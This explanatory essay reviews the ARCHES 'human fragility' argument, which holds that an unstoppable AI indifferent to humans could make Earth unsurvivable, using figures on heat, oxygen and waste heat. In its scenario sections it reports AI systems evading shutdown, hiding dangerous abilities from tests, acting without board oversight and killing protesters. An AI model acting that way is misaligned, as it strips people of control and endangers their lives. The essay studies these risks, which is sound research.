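# The human fragility argument: why an AI indifferent to humans could be lethal

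## What does the human fragility argument say?

According to the human fragility argument, artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction without anyone, or anything, aiming at it. People can live only within a narrow range of physical conditions. They need oxygen, water, food, and temperatures and radiation levels within certain bounds. Machines need far less. So if an AI technology made large changes to the whole Earth and nobody could stop it, conditions would probably end up outside the range in which people can live, unless somebody had taken care to keep them within it. Pollution causes unintended harm in a similar way, as when waste from a factory kills the fish in a river.

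Critch and Krueger (2020) gave the argument its name and wording in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. Andrew Critch was then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at UC Berkeley, and David Krueger was at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. Only about two pages of the report deal with fragility. Most of the rest surveys twenty-nine technical research directions, from inferring what people want to shutting systems down safely, and considers how each might raise or lower humanity's chances of survival.

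Critch and Krueger wrote for AI researchers who were already somewhat interested in the subject, and hoped to steer technical work towards human survival. They state that their main goal is not to show that AI is likely to cause extinction. So the fragility argument is best read as a reason to work on a problem rather than as a forecast.

They chose to study extinction rather than global catastrophe in general because it is a fairly concrete outcome and nearly everyone agrees that it matters. They also thought any extinction in the next century would almost certainly come from human activity. Nature has not wiped out humanity in the past 100 centuries. By Laplace's rule of succession, something that has not happened in *n* trials has a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of happening in the next, which puts the chance of natural extinction in the next century at about 1 per cent.

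### Prepotence

The argument applies to AI systems that Critch and Krueger call *prepotent*, an old English word meaning very powerful or predominant. An AI system is prepotent if deploying it would transform the Earth in a way that is both "at least as impactful as humanity" and "unstoppable to humanity". The first condition means that the transformation would be at least as significant as everything humans have done to the planet so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions. The second means that no group of humans alive at the time could stop or reverse it.

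The second clause requires that people be unable to stop the change even if everyone in the group suddenly agrees that it must stop. A technology that people fail to halt only because they disagree about it is therefore not prepotent. Coal burning would fail the test, since people could end it if all of them agreed to. A technology can still be prepotent if people keep some influence over what it does to the Earth, because redirecting a change does not count as stopping it.

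Critch and Krueger use "AI system" to mean any collection of one or more automated decision-making units, whether or not the units cooperate or were built by the same people. A prepotent system could therefore be a single program or all the programs in an economy. If a system becomes prepotent after it is already in use, they count that moment as a deployment, because people lose control from then on.

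They answer "probably yes" to whether anyone could build a prepotent system, because human beings are a product of evolution and there is no reason to think that evolution reached the physical limit of what can control an environment. This argument supports only the claim that such a system is possible. They also describe three capabilities that might make a system prepotent.

- *Technological autonomy* is the ability to outdo the combined efforts of the world's top scientists, engineers and industry professionals in new, independent research and engineering. A system with this ability might build other systems that are prepotent. It might also be prepotent itself, if its activities spread through the physical world in a way that people could not contend with, much as wild animals cannot contend with the spread of human industry.
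- *Replication speed* is the ability to make copies and use up the Earth's resources too quickly for civilisation to intervene. The example is a virus, which takes apart the cells of a large organism to get material for more viruses. The organism dies as a side effect. In no ordinary sense is the virus more intelligent than its host; it has only to overwhelm or get round the immune system, which is one narrow problem.
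- *Social acumen* is the ability to manipulate nations into giving up control of their resources, suddenly or by degrees. Critch and Krueger point to the Holocaust, which they attribute in large part to the words of one highly influential person at a time of political unrest.

The virus is the most useful of these examples for what follows, because it separates the power to kill from intelligence.

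Two older terms have related meanings. The Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, used "transformative AI" for technology that roughly meets the first clause of the definition. Prepotent AI is transformative AI that people cannot stop. "Superintelligence" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's word for an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would probably be unstoppable, but a system could be prepotent without being skilled in most fields. On the web page that introduces Critch and Krueger's report, Critch calls prepotence a weaker property than human-level AI or superintelligence, but enough for a substantial existential risk. "Weaker" is a little imprecise, since a human-level AI that people could switch off would not be prepotent.

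Bostrom's case also relies on the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources. The thesis applies to systems that behave more or less like rational agents, choosing actions to serve their goals. Critch and Krueger wanted to avoid that assumption, so they classify AI systems by their effects on the world and rely as little as they can on "agency", "beliefs" or "desires". Someone who thinks it is confused to say that a machine wants things can therefore still accept their definition. The drawback is that we can't use the definition to predict which changes a prepotent system would make. With a theory of goals we could predict at least some of them, perhaps more computers and power stations. The fragility argument has to rest instead on the size of the change and the fact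 that nobody can stop it.

### Unsurvivable AI

A prepotent technology is not bad by definition. Critch and Krueger call an AI system *unsurvivable* if its deployment would bring about conditions in which the human species cannot survive. They count a prepotent system as misaligned only if it is unsurvivable, and they call such a system misaligned prepotent AI, or MPAI. (Alignment is the problem of making an AI system behave in accordance with the values of a person, an institution or humanity as a whole.) Any unsurvivable system is prepotent by their definitions, because a change that humans cannot survive is both vast and beyond human power to stop. MPAI and unsurvivable AI are therefore the same class of systems.

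This is a very low standard for alignment. A prepotent AI that left a few thousand people alive in misery would meet it. Critch and Krueger accept that a different threshold might suit other purposes, but they chose survival and set aside the difficulty of defining alignment with something as divided as humanity. Oddly, a system that caused human extinction would not count as unsurvivable if people could have prevented the extinction at every point but failed to. Critch and Krueger leave open whether a system would "bring about" the ruin of the Earth by building a second system that ruined it.

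With misalignment defined this way, whether a prepotent AI would be misaligned depends on whether humans could survive it. The definition of prepotence means that the AI, once deployed, would transform the Earth and people could not stop it, but it does not establish how likely they would be to survive. The fragility argument addresses that question, and it is why Critch and Krueger suggest that prepotent systems may be unsurvivable by default.

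### The premises and the conclusion

Critch and Krueger put the argument itself in four sentences. With the reasoning that leads up to them, it runs as follows.

1. Humans can survive only in highly specific physical conditions, compared with the range in which machines can operate. Most potential future states of the Earth fall outside those conditions and are unsurvivable.
2. A prepotent AI technology would, by definition, change the Earth on a global scale, and no group of humans could stop or reverse the change.
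3. Many kinds of change, if they compounded over time, would end up violating at least one of the conditions that humans need.
4. Absent any effort to make the system safe, nothing keeps its effects within the survivable range.
5. So if people deploy a prepotent AI "absent any effort to render it safe", it will probably make the Earth unsurvivable.

The argument needs something like the fourth premise, though Critch and Krueger do not state it. If most possible states of the Earth are deadly, that is alarming only if nothing favours the few that are not. In place of this premise, they compare an arbitrarily generated prepotent AI with an arbitrarily generated planet, and much of the later dispute is about whether that comparison is fair.

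For the third premise, Critch and Krueger grant that any particular route to an unsurvivable Earth is unlikely, but argue that there are so many routes that the small chances add up. As an invented example, suppose that humans depend on seven conditions, and that a prepotent technology has an independent one-in-ten chance of violating each of them. The chance that all seven hold is 0.9⁷, or about 48 per cent, which leaves a 52 per cent chance that the Earth becomes unsurvivable. This calculation assumes independence. If a single safeguard protected all seven conditions, the small chances would not add up in this way.

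The conclusion is about a prepotent system that nobody has tried to make safe. Critch and Krueger say that survival is possible, and that more and better coordinated effort would lower the risk. They do not put a number on the risk. They write that without "a rigorous theory of global human safety", it is hard to tell how dangerous any particular system would be, or how much of the danger further effort could remove.

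The argument also has a statistical form. Any prepotent AI that people deploy would be a draw from a distribution of possible systems, and that distribution depends on how much effort goes into safety. If people deploy one, the probability that the Earth becomes unsurvivable is high without coordinated safety effort, and falls as the amount and quality of that effort rise. How steeply it falls is unknown, and the argument doesn't cover how likely people are to deploy such a system. For developers who make some effort, but perhaps not enough, the argument implies that more effort would lower the risk, but not by how much.

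Critch and Krueger don't say whether ordinary professional care would be enough to keep a prepotent technology safe, but they cite two bodies of research that bear on the question. Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) implies that catastrophic failures are normal in complex systems with tightly coupled parts. Research on highly reliable organisations suggests that people can run hazardous systems for decades without incident if they manage them well. Even that record would offer little reassurance, because a prepotent technology would have to stay safe indefinitely. Critch and Krueger wonder why anyone would try to develop one when AI that is not prepotent might also be highly beneficial.

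### Forerunners

The worry about losing control is much older than ARCHES. Critch and Krueger trace it to Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected thinking machines to take control at some stage, and to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 about machines whose actions are too fast and irrevocable for people to intervene. They cite four later works for the claim that extinction by some route is much more likely than extinction by any particular route, though these works differ more than the shared citation suggests.

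Yudkowsky (2008) contributed the idea of lethal indifference in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter in the Oxford volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*. An AI that could rearrange matter on a large scale would be fatal to people unless it considered how its changes would affect them, because human bodies are made of atoms that have other uses. This is the closest of the four to the argument in ARCHES.

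Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, examined when powerful AI systems with preferences indifferent to humans would start a conflict with humanity and when they would cooperate. The answer is partly reassuring, because an AI that might lose such a conflict has less reason to start one. Murray Shanahan's *The Technological Singularity* (2015) introduces general readers to the prospect of AI that overtakes human intelligence and surveys how that could turn out. According to Penguin Random House's description, Shanahan meant to explore scenarios rather than make predictions.

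The fourth work, Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which Critch and Krueger cite from a 2018 manuscript, supplied the pattern of disaster by default. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that at some level of technology devastation becomes extremely likely unless the world greatly strengthens its policing and global governance. This is rather weak support for a claim about extinction, because Bostrom sets the threshold for devastation well short of extinction, at the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or a halving of global output for more than a decade, and regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question.

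The human fragility argument is unrelated to the "Argument from Human Frailty" in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025). According to the latter, society need not spend heavily on the risk from superintelligence, because curbing the reckless, unwise or malicious conduct of ordinary people would prevent the same disasters. The names are easy to mix up. The Future of Life Institute lists a chapter called "Human frailty" in its show notes for a podcast interview with Critch about ARCHES.

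### Technological autonomy in late 2026

Critch and Krueger judged the AI systems of 2020 too limited to pose an existential risk. Systems have since moved a long way towards the first of the three capabilities. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported on tests of public models for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI. The tests rate a task by how long people take to finish it. In METR's earlier measurements, the length of the tasks that leading models could complete doubled every four months. The November 2026 update adds much longer tasks and finds some capabilities still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models are weaker at tasks that require judgement. METR staff found none of the evaluations that models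 designed for them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Technological autonomy, which means outdoing the world's top scientists, engineers and industry professionals combined, is a much higher standard than any of these tests sets.

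## How easily could machine activity make the Earth unsurvivable?

ARCHES, by Critch and Krueger, lists seven physical conditions that people need: oxygen in the air, liquid water, air and water free of poisons, low radiation, suitable air pressure, suitable temperature, and complex food they can digest. It gives no figures for them. Adding figures shows that a very large industry could break some of these conditions fairly easily, but that breaking others would be close to impossible.

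People can live with less oxygen than one might expect. In La Rinconada, a Peruvian mining town about 5,100 metres above sea level, the air pressure is little more than half what it is on the coast. Each breath contains about as much oxygen as a breath of sea-level air with an oxygen content of 11 per cent instead of 21. People tolerate a lack of water less well, and can die within days without it. *Homeothermy, microclimate and heat tolerance* (Marino, 2026), a commentary on how mammals cope with heat, gives the minimum a resting adult must drink as about one litre a day in mild conditions, rising to four or more for someone moving about in the heat. A whole-body radiation dose of about 4 grays in a short time kills roughly half of people who go untreated.

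Machines can work far outside these limits. NASA's Curiosity rover has operated since 2012 on Mars, where the air pressure is less than a hundredth of the Earth's. Its main processor, the RAD750, works from −55 °C to 125 °C and can withstand a radiation dose of at least 2,000 grays. Critch and Krueger point out that machines also already run under the ocean and in space, where people need machines to keep them alive.

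Comparing a finished machine with a living person is a little unfair. People built the Curiosity rover in factories on Earth, and a chip factory needs very pure water and filtered air. Nobody has run one on Mars. An industry that builds and repairs machines can therefore operate in fewer environments than the machines can. Still, it doesn't need crops or breathable air, and a few degrees of warming would cause it minor problems at most.

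### How much heat a person can survive

Heat is the limit researchers have studied most closely. They usually state it as a wet-bulb temperature, the reading on a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth, which depends on humidity as well as heat. Even at rest, the body produces heat that it has to get rid of. When the air is hotter than the skin, it can do so only by evaporating sweat, and less sweat evaporates in humid air. In 2010 Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber proposed that six hours at a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C would kill anyone, even a healthy person sitting unclothed in the shade.

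Later work suggests that this limit is much too high in dry heat. Vanos, Guzman-Echavarria and colleagues (2023), in *A physiological approach for assessing human survivability and liveability to heat*, modelled how fast women of different ages would heat up, and counted them as dead once their core temperature reached 43 °C. In very humid air, the women's six-hour limits came within about 1.3 °C of the 35 °C limit. At 25 per cent humidity, young women could survive a wet-bulb temperature of only 31.3 °C, and women over 65 only 27.8 °C. At 10 per cent, the older women's limit fell to 21.9 °C, which corresponds to an air temperature of 46.4 °C. Under the 35 °C rule, they could survive more than 60 °C in air that dry. The modelled limits are lower in dry air because a body can make only so much sweat, and lower still for older women because they make less.

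Marino reports that in climate-chamber experiments, the core temperature of people doing light activity can start to climb steadily at wet-bulb temperatures of about 30 to 31 °C. The body begins to lose control of its temperature at this point, and death would come later. Marino prefers to describe critical combinations of humidity, air temperature, wind, sunshine and exertion, because no single threshold fits all cases.

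By contrast, *HomoTherm* compares four models of heat exchange and finds that three put the survival limit higher, above 37 °C wet-bulb, assuming people can sweat enough. The model that gives 35 °C holds the skin at a fixed temperature, but real skin warms up in hot conditions and so sheds more heat. The true limit could therefore be above or below 35 °C, although the evidence for a lower limit in dry heat seems strong.

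None of these limits is the temperature at which a population dies out. *Reclassifying lethal heat* reports that none of the lethal heatwaves in its catalogue passed 35 °C wet-bulb, and that 56.5 per cent stayed below 25 °C. Those heatwaves killed some of the people exposed and left most alive. Extinction would depend on how much of the Earth became too hot for anyone. *Observational and model evidence together support wide-spread exposure to noncompensable heat* summarises Sherwood and Huber's simulations, which implied that the world would have to warm by 5 to 7 °C on average before some places passed 35 °C wet-bulb every year. Later simulations found that the Persian Gulf and South Asia could pass it in occasional years after 3 to 4 °C of warming.

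### Waste heat

Industry could warm the Earth that much by emitting greenhouse gases. It could also do so without fossil fuels, because nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) calculates what this heat would do to a planet whose energy use kept growing.

Humanity uses about 20 terawatts, and the Earth absorbs about 122,000 terawatts of sunlight. Waste heat is thus less than a fiftieth of 1 per cent of the sunlight, and its effect on the climate is negligible. To stay in balance, the planet must radiate away any extra heat, and it radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. If waste heat equals a fraction *x* of absorbed sunlight, and the average surface temperature starts at 288 K (about 15 °C), the warming is

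ΔT = 288 × [(1 + *x*)^(1/4) − 1].

This gives 0.7 °C for *x* = 0.01 and 6.9 °C for *x* = 0.1. The table adds three thresholds that Balbi and Lingam take from other research. Warming of 6 °C might be enough to make ecosystems collapse worldwide. Warming of 12 °C could make large parts of the Earth too hot for placental mammals, including humans. Warming of about 42 °C would cause a "moist greenhouse", in which the planet could lose much of its liquid water.

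| Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Power used (terawatts) | Doublings from today | Warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,220 | 5.9 | 0.7 °C |
| 8.6% | 10,500 | 9.0 | 6 °C |
| 10% | 12,200 | 9.3 | 6.9 °C |
| 18% | 21,600 | 10.1 | 12 °C |
| 72% | 88,300 | 12.1 | 42 °C |

These warming estimates are probably too low, as Balbi and Lingam acknowledge, because the formula leaves out changes in the atmosphere that would add to the heating. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 3.9 watts per square metre, and climate scientists' central estimate is that this eventually warms the Earth by about 3 °C. At the same rate, waste heat at 1 per cent of absorbed sunlight, or 2.4 watts per square metre, would warm it by about 1.8 °C rather than the formula's 0.7 °C. At 10 per cent the warming would be about 18 °C, though the rate may not hold so far from today's climate.

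Human energy use has risen by about 2 per cent a year since 1800. At that pace it doubles every 35 years, so nine or ten doublings would take roughly 300 to 350 years. A machine economy that doubled every year would take nine or ten years. Machines that gave off a tenth as much heat for the same work would delay each threshold by only a little over three doublings.

This assumes that the energy comes from a source such as nuclear power, which releases stored energy as heat. Solar panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the Earth anyway, and add heat only by reflecting less sunlight than the surface beneath them did. In Balbi and Lingam's model, perfectly black and perfectly efficient panels would add at most 0.3 units of heat for each unit of power. By the same reasoning, panels that turn a fifth of the light into electricity would add up to 1.5 units of heat per unit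 of electricity, compared with about three for a nuclear plant that is one-third efficient.

Solar power poses a different problem because it takes up land. The ground receives about 180 watts of sunlight per square metre on average, and a panel might turn 36 of those into electricity. After eight doublings of today's energy use, panels would have to cover 142 million of the Earth's 149 million square kilometres of land. Long before that, they would compete with farms and forests for space, so an industry running on sunlight could starve people even if it didn't overheat them.

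Moving industry into space would relieve both problems, since machines there could shed their heat without warming the Earth. Collecting power in space and beaming it down would still warm the planet, because it would add energy that would not otherwise have reached the surface. Enough collectors between the Earth and the Sun would create the opposite danger by shading and cooling the planet.

### Oxygen and the other conditions

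Oxygen is much harder to exhaust. The atmosphere holds about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ kilograms of it, and burning fossil fuels uses up roughly 4 × 10¹³ kilograms a year, or 0.003 per cent. At that rate the supply would last about 30,000 years even if plants put none back. If the rate doubled nine times, the oxygen would last only about sixty years, but the fuel would run out first. Burning 10,000 billion tonnes of carbon, a generous estimate of the usable fossil carbon in the ground, would take only about 3 per cent of the oxygen, and the carbon dioxide would become a serious danger long before then. If every plant died, the oxygen would still last for thousands of years, and people would starve long before it ran out.

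Oxygen is so secure because there is so much of it. Carbon dioxide makes up only about 0.04 per cent of the air, so the same burning that removes 0.003 per cent of the oxygen each year raises the amount of carbon dioxide by about 0.6 per cent. Likewise, if a poison is harmful at a few parts per million and stays in the air, comparatively little industry is needed to reach a harmful level. Air pressure would be the hardest of these to make deadly, because industry would have to add or remove a large fraction of the atmosphere's mass, which is about 5 × 10¹⁸ kilograms.

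Food may be the weakest point, because it comes from living things with their own needs. Wheat needs soil, rain and a suitable season, and anything that ruins these conditions endangers people even if they could tolerate the change themselves.

Critch and Krueger are right that many kinds of change could break a condition humans need to survive, but some of these conditions are much more exposed than others. They are also connected, since warming would affect water and food as well as harming people directly. Most of the danger seems to come from heat, loss of food and pollution.

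### RAND's study of extinction

A study by the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, gives reason to doubt that AI could easily kill everyone. Three researchers set out to test the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. One of them, Michael Vermeer, explained in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they expected people to be too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed for AI to wipe out. They took as given that an AI was trying to kill everyone, and examined whether it could succeed through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate heating of the climate.

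*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, but could not rule out extinction by disease. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the report describes deliberate heating of the Earth as a true extinction threat that might falsify its hypothesis. The RAND team could not see clearly what part AI would play in the heating. In every scenario, the AI would need to aim to cause extinction, control important physical systems, keep going without human maintenance, and be able to persuade or deceive people.

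Human extinction is hard to bring about in large part because there are so many people. A disaster that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. This is a serious problem for any claim that a global catastrophe would probably kill everyone.

The study has less bearing on side effects than its conclusions suggest. The report says extinction in these scenarios would not be plausible "unless an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome", and Vermeer writes that none of them could happen by accident. But the team examined three methods of killing, and did not study an industry that grew until it had used up the land or overheated the planet. The team also argued that nobody could heat the climate to a deadly degree by accident, because whoever did it would have to hide the work from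 human observers and hence would have to intend the result, The Sociable reports. But concealment matters only if people who found out could stop the heating. They could not stop a prepotent AI, so it could heat the planet openly and without intending to kill anyone.

An attacker who wants to kill everyone has to worry about survivors who hide, regroup and fight back, but once people have lost control for good, there is no deadline. Something that is unlikely to kill the last survivors in any one decade might still do so eventually. If the chance were 1 per cent per decade, and stayed there, people would have only a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. Unlimited time makes extinction likely only if the pressure continues, however. Machine activity might level off, or survivors might get better at coping, and in either case the yearly risk could fall so fast that most of the total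 risk lay in the early years.

### A fragile body and a resilient species

The physiological limits apply to an unprotected body, and people have long lived in places where an unprotected body would die. Staff at the South Pole, for example, live through winters colder than −60 °C in heated buildings. *Simplicity lacks robustness when projecting heat-health outcomes in a changing climate* makes the same point about the 35 °C threshold, which can understate the danger to people who are old, ill or at work but can also overstate the danger to a society that knows how to shield itself from its climate.

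Critch and Krueger draw a conclusion about the whole species from evidence about the human body. That step requires showing that no group of people anywhere could maintain a place to live. People who could not stop the environmental change might still move to a cooler region, dig shelters or grow food indoors.

People might not be able to live in shelters indefinitely. A polar station depends on fuel, food and spare parts from elsewhere, and so would most shelters. If AI systems controlled the land, the power stations and the factories, people might know how to survive but lack the means. The argument therefore needs a change that is either too extreme for any shelter or also takes away the resources people would need to adapt. RAND's point about dispersal is a good answer to a sudden disaster that leaves the rest of the world habitable, but a weaker answer to a lasting change that reaches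 every refuge.

Adaptation also gives people less time than it seems to if waste heat keeps doubling. In the simple heat model, only about three doublings separate the warming that might bring down ecosystems from the warming that would threaten the oceans, so people who learned to live with eight times as much waste heat would gain only those three doublings. If growth stopped somewhere in between, however, humanity might escape extinction, with a remnant surviving in the coolest parts of the world, even though billions of people had died.

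## How could it happen if no one intends it?

Few people would knowingly let an industry grow until it covered the world's farmland or overheated the planet. Critch and Krueger list nine types of error or bad social condition that could lead people to deploy an AI they cannot survive. Three of these rely on the fragility argument to link losing control of the AI to human extinction.

### Losing control by mistake

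In *uncoordinated development* (type 1a), no single team is responsible for the dangerous system. Suppose Group A deploys a powerful AI system that manages machine-learning projects online. The system isn't prepotent, because it lacks one key cognitive ability. At about the same time, Group B releases an open-source algorithm. Group A's system finds the algorithm, uses it to gain the missing ability and becomes prepotent. Neither group intended to build a prepotent system, and nobody worked on making the combination safe. Some members of each group might have seen the danger and carried on because their incentives favoured it. Critch and Krueger compare this to carbon emissions, which countries keep producing for local economic reasons although the total is dangerous. They warn that the world could accumulate "AI pollution" in the same way.

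*Unrecognised prepotence* (type 1b) can involve just one team. The developers may misjudge a system before they release it, or fail to notice that it becomes prepotent afterwards. Testing might make this worse, because if developers reject every system that displays a dangerous ability, the ones they keep may include some that have the ability but don't display it. Critch and Krueger note that this could happen without the system intending to deceive anyone.

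Critch and Krueger conclude that in both cases the system is relatively likely to be unsurvivable. This conclusion goes a little further than the fragility argument, which covers only systems that nobody has tried to make safe. Group A may have worked hard on safety, and so may a team that underestimated its own system. Critch and Krueger point out that the second group's safety work would rest on false assumptions about what the system could do. That is a good reason to expect more failures, but some precautions would presumably still work.

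*Economic displacement* (type 2b) is slower and needs no technical surprise. AI systems replace workers and then whole companies, until autonomous corporations do most of the world's trading and consuming. Critch and Krueger consider this bleak but not yet a threat to survival. They think it would become one if the corporations also took over mining, oil drilling and forestry, because they could then supply one another with everything they need. People would have nothing to offer in trade, and so no leverage. The machine economy as a whole might then be prepotent even if no company in it was. Its waste and its use of resources would endanger people unless the leading corporations agreed to provide them with something like welfare and environmental protection.

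### The Production Web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) illustrates economic displacement with a story called the Production Web.

1. Technology companies sell software that recommends business decisions. Managers discover that it can direct their staff without them, and it spreads through nearly every industry. Companies that automate slowly fall behind.
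2. Highly automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities start to trade with one another, and with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together they form a "production web" that needs no input from companies outside it.
3. One company in the web develops software that can do engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years software and robots replace the human workers at most of these companies, who leave with generous retirement packages.
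4. Banks are too slow for the companies, which switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail. Goods are so cheap that nobody can persuade a court that the companies are harming consumers.
5. People eventually realise that the companies' objectives are at odds with human survival. By then the companies' facilities are well defended and supply people's basic needs, so nobody can shut them down.
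6. The companies no longer need to please people. They gradually use up or destroy resources "critical to human survival but non-critical to machines", such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until people can no longer live.

The last step depends on human fragility, and Critch gives no quantities for it. Losing farmland and drinking water seems plausible if the industry keeps growing, but oxygen is a poor example.

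Critch retells the story with different details. In one version, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, banks automate themselves and keep the companies' business, while countries with strict regulations have to loosen them or decline. A much faster version starts with automated trading organisations, and factories that build other factories appear in its second year. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more a day. At that rate, one factory would become about 60 million in ten days if none ran out of materials.

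Every version ends the same way because each depends on what Critch calls a robust agent-agnostic process, which tends towards the same result whoever carries out the steps. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. Different people may take the lead, and anyone who wanders off will catch up, but the group still gets there. In the Production Web, the process is competition to produce. A company that refuses to automate loses business to one that automates, so shutting down or reforming a single company mostly changes who does the work. People could respond by building AI systems with strong enough preferences against human extinction, or by making the competition less intense. Critch thinks they may need to do both.

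One reviewer of the post objected that Critch assumes large parts of the economy always make the most efficient change. Big companies can stay inefficient for years, and customers can rebel. Such friction would slow the process, but it would prevent the outcome only if it lasted.

### Would companies destroy what their shareholders need?

In the discussion of Critch's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano asked why AI systems that served a company's owners would let those owners die. Competition explains why companies produce and reinvest as much as they can, but it doesn't determine what they do with the proceeds. A company could grow as fast as its rivals and still use its wealth as its shareholders wished. If food ran short, its AI could work as hard to secure food for them as it had to build factories. An AI chief executive that saw disaster coming could also warn the board.

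Critch replied that how well an AI serves its owners is a matter of degree, and that competition would make it serve them less well. At first the AI chief executive meets regularly with the board, which corrects its course. The meetings slow the company, so the board tells the AI to act without them. The AI may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board would like the others to slow down, but they fail to reach an agreement. Critch therefore thought extra research effort would do more good helping companies and countries cooperate than making each AI more obedient.

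Christiano disagreed. He argued that an AI that keeps its owners happy from one decision to the next, while understanding that its actions will lead to their deaths, is a central example of misalignment. In his view, the story is dangerous exactly to the extent that its AI systems are misaligned in the ordinary sense. Another participant suggested that the two were imagining checks that took different amounts of effort. If a small team could check an AI's course in a couple of days, an AI that skipped the check would start out only slightly misaligned. If the check took a large share of the effort that went into training the AI, Christiano's description would fit better.

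Carl Shulman, whose 2010 paper on conflict with AI is a forerunner of the fragility argument, thought governments would step in. The United States, its allies and China together then had roughly two-fifths of the world economy. They regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than imminent extinction. If their AI advisers were honest, their leaders would learn of the danger in time, and a handful of governments could force a slowdown. He acknowledged that this might change if AI let small firms or countries match the great powers before anyone could block them.

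Christiano seems to be right about the companies in the story. Critch writes that their true objectives are large, opaque networks of parameters, tuned to produce good business results, which comes close to admitting that nobody has aligned the companies with their shareholders. If an AI did serve its shareholders, at least they would live, and ARCHES requires only that humanity survive. But as another commenter pointed out, a company can raise its share price at its shareholders' expense, for instance by poisoning the place where they live.

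This objection doesn't refute the fragility argument, because that argument is about AI that gives no weight to human survival. But the objection does make it doubtful that competition alone would turn AI that cares for its owners into AI that lets them starve.

### An economy that doesn't need people

Companies and governments often act against people's interests, yet they keep billions of people alive. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), which Krueger co-wrote, argues that this is because they depend on people. Economies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so a system that fails to meet basic human needs eventually collapses. If AI takes over all those roles, a system can neglect those needs without collapsing. No AI has to seize power for this to happen, and each one may be following its instructions.

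This explanation supports the fragility argument at its weakest point, the unstated premise that nothing would keep an AI technology's effects within the range people can survive. Industry has a limit at present because it would stop if its workers died, but a self-sustaining machine economy would not have that limit.

In the milder of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay rich through investments or state payments but lose their say over the economy. In the worse one, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and suppliers stop making necessities because selling to machines is more profitable. People could go hungry even while entertainment was almost free. Kulveit and colleagues write that disempowerment "could plausibly lead to human extinction or similar outcomes", partly because human flourishing requires a lot of resources. But bare survival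 requires far fewer, so a machine economy could take most of what people now use and still leave some of them alive. They also count a permanent loss of human influence as an existential catastrophe, so their warning doesn't depend on extinction.

People would presumably resist. Kulveit and colleagues expect resistance to be difficult, because companies that profit from automation can use the money to influence governments and public opinion. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) finds their account one-sided because it includes feedback that makes the danger worse but none that would hold it back, and shows a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička expects the spread of AI to provoke major social conflict, which could halt or reverse the slide or lead to some other outcome. This is a fair criticism of any forecast that simply extends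 present trends. But opposition would have to succeed before the machine economy became prepotent, since by definition nobody could stop it after that.

In a scenario by Critch and the University of Toronto mathematician Jacob Tsimerman (2025), opposition comes too late. Their paper, *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sorts the ways in which AI might lead to "omnicide", the killing of all or almost all humans. It classes an omnicide as unintentional if no intent to kill lay behind the deaths, and divides the other cases by whether the intent belonged to a state, another institution, an individual or an AI. The paper leaves out extinction through falling birth rates. It also offers no solutions, because any solution raises political questions about who should hold the power to prevent omnicide.

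In the unintentional scenario, people give away political power as well as economic power. Humanoid robots become common from 2027, and many people come to see them as friends. Some countries grant them legal rights and later let AI systems hold elected office. In 2030 robots join the workforce as legal persons, and they soon do most of the world's producing and consuming. In more and more regions, land earns more from solar panels than from crops. Food runs short, and pollution that is harmless to machines gets worse in some places. People protest, but the robots greatly outnumber them. The world abandons agriculture, and within a few years most of the remaining people die of starvation or other side effects.

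This scenario is more physically credible than the loss of oxygen in the Production Web. Machines do deliberately kill violent protesters "as pests", but Critch and Tsimerman still class it as unintentional, presumably because hunger causes most of the deaths. The scenario also stops short of extinction. They write that most of the remaining people die, which leaves open whether a few could live on land that no machine had a use for.

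### Critch's forecast and two remedies

In October 2024 Critch estimated a 35 per cent chance that people would go extinct because they lost control of one of the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) systems, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. In a passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote, Critch gave a further 50 per cent chance that people would survive the arrival of AGI but gradually cede control of the Earth to it, and then die out through pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or all three. Critch placed most of this probability between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. That left a 15 per cent chance of survival.

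Critch's estimates were much lower in 2021. Critch gave at least 10 per cent to an extinction this century in which rival cultures gradually lose control of their technology, and at most about 3 per cent to a world takeover by a single power. The categories don't match exactly, but the change is large. Human fragility can't explain it, because the body's limits were the same in both years. The forecast depends mainly on how Critch expects people to behave.

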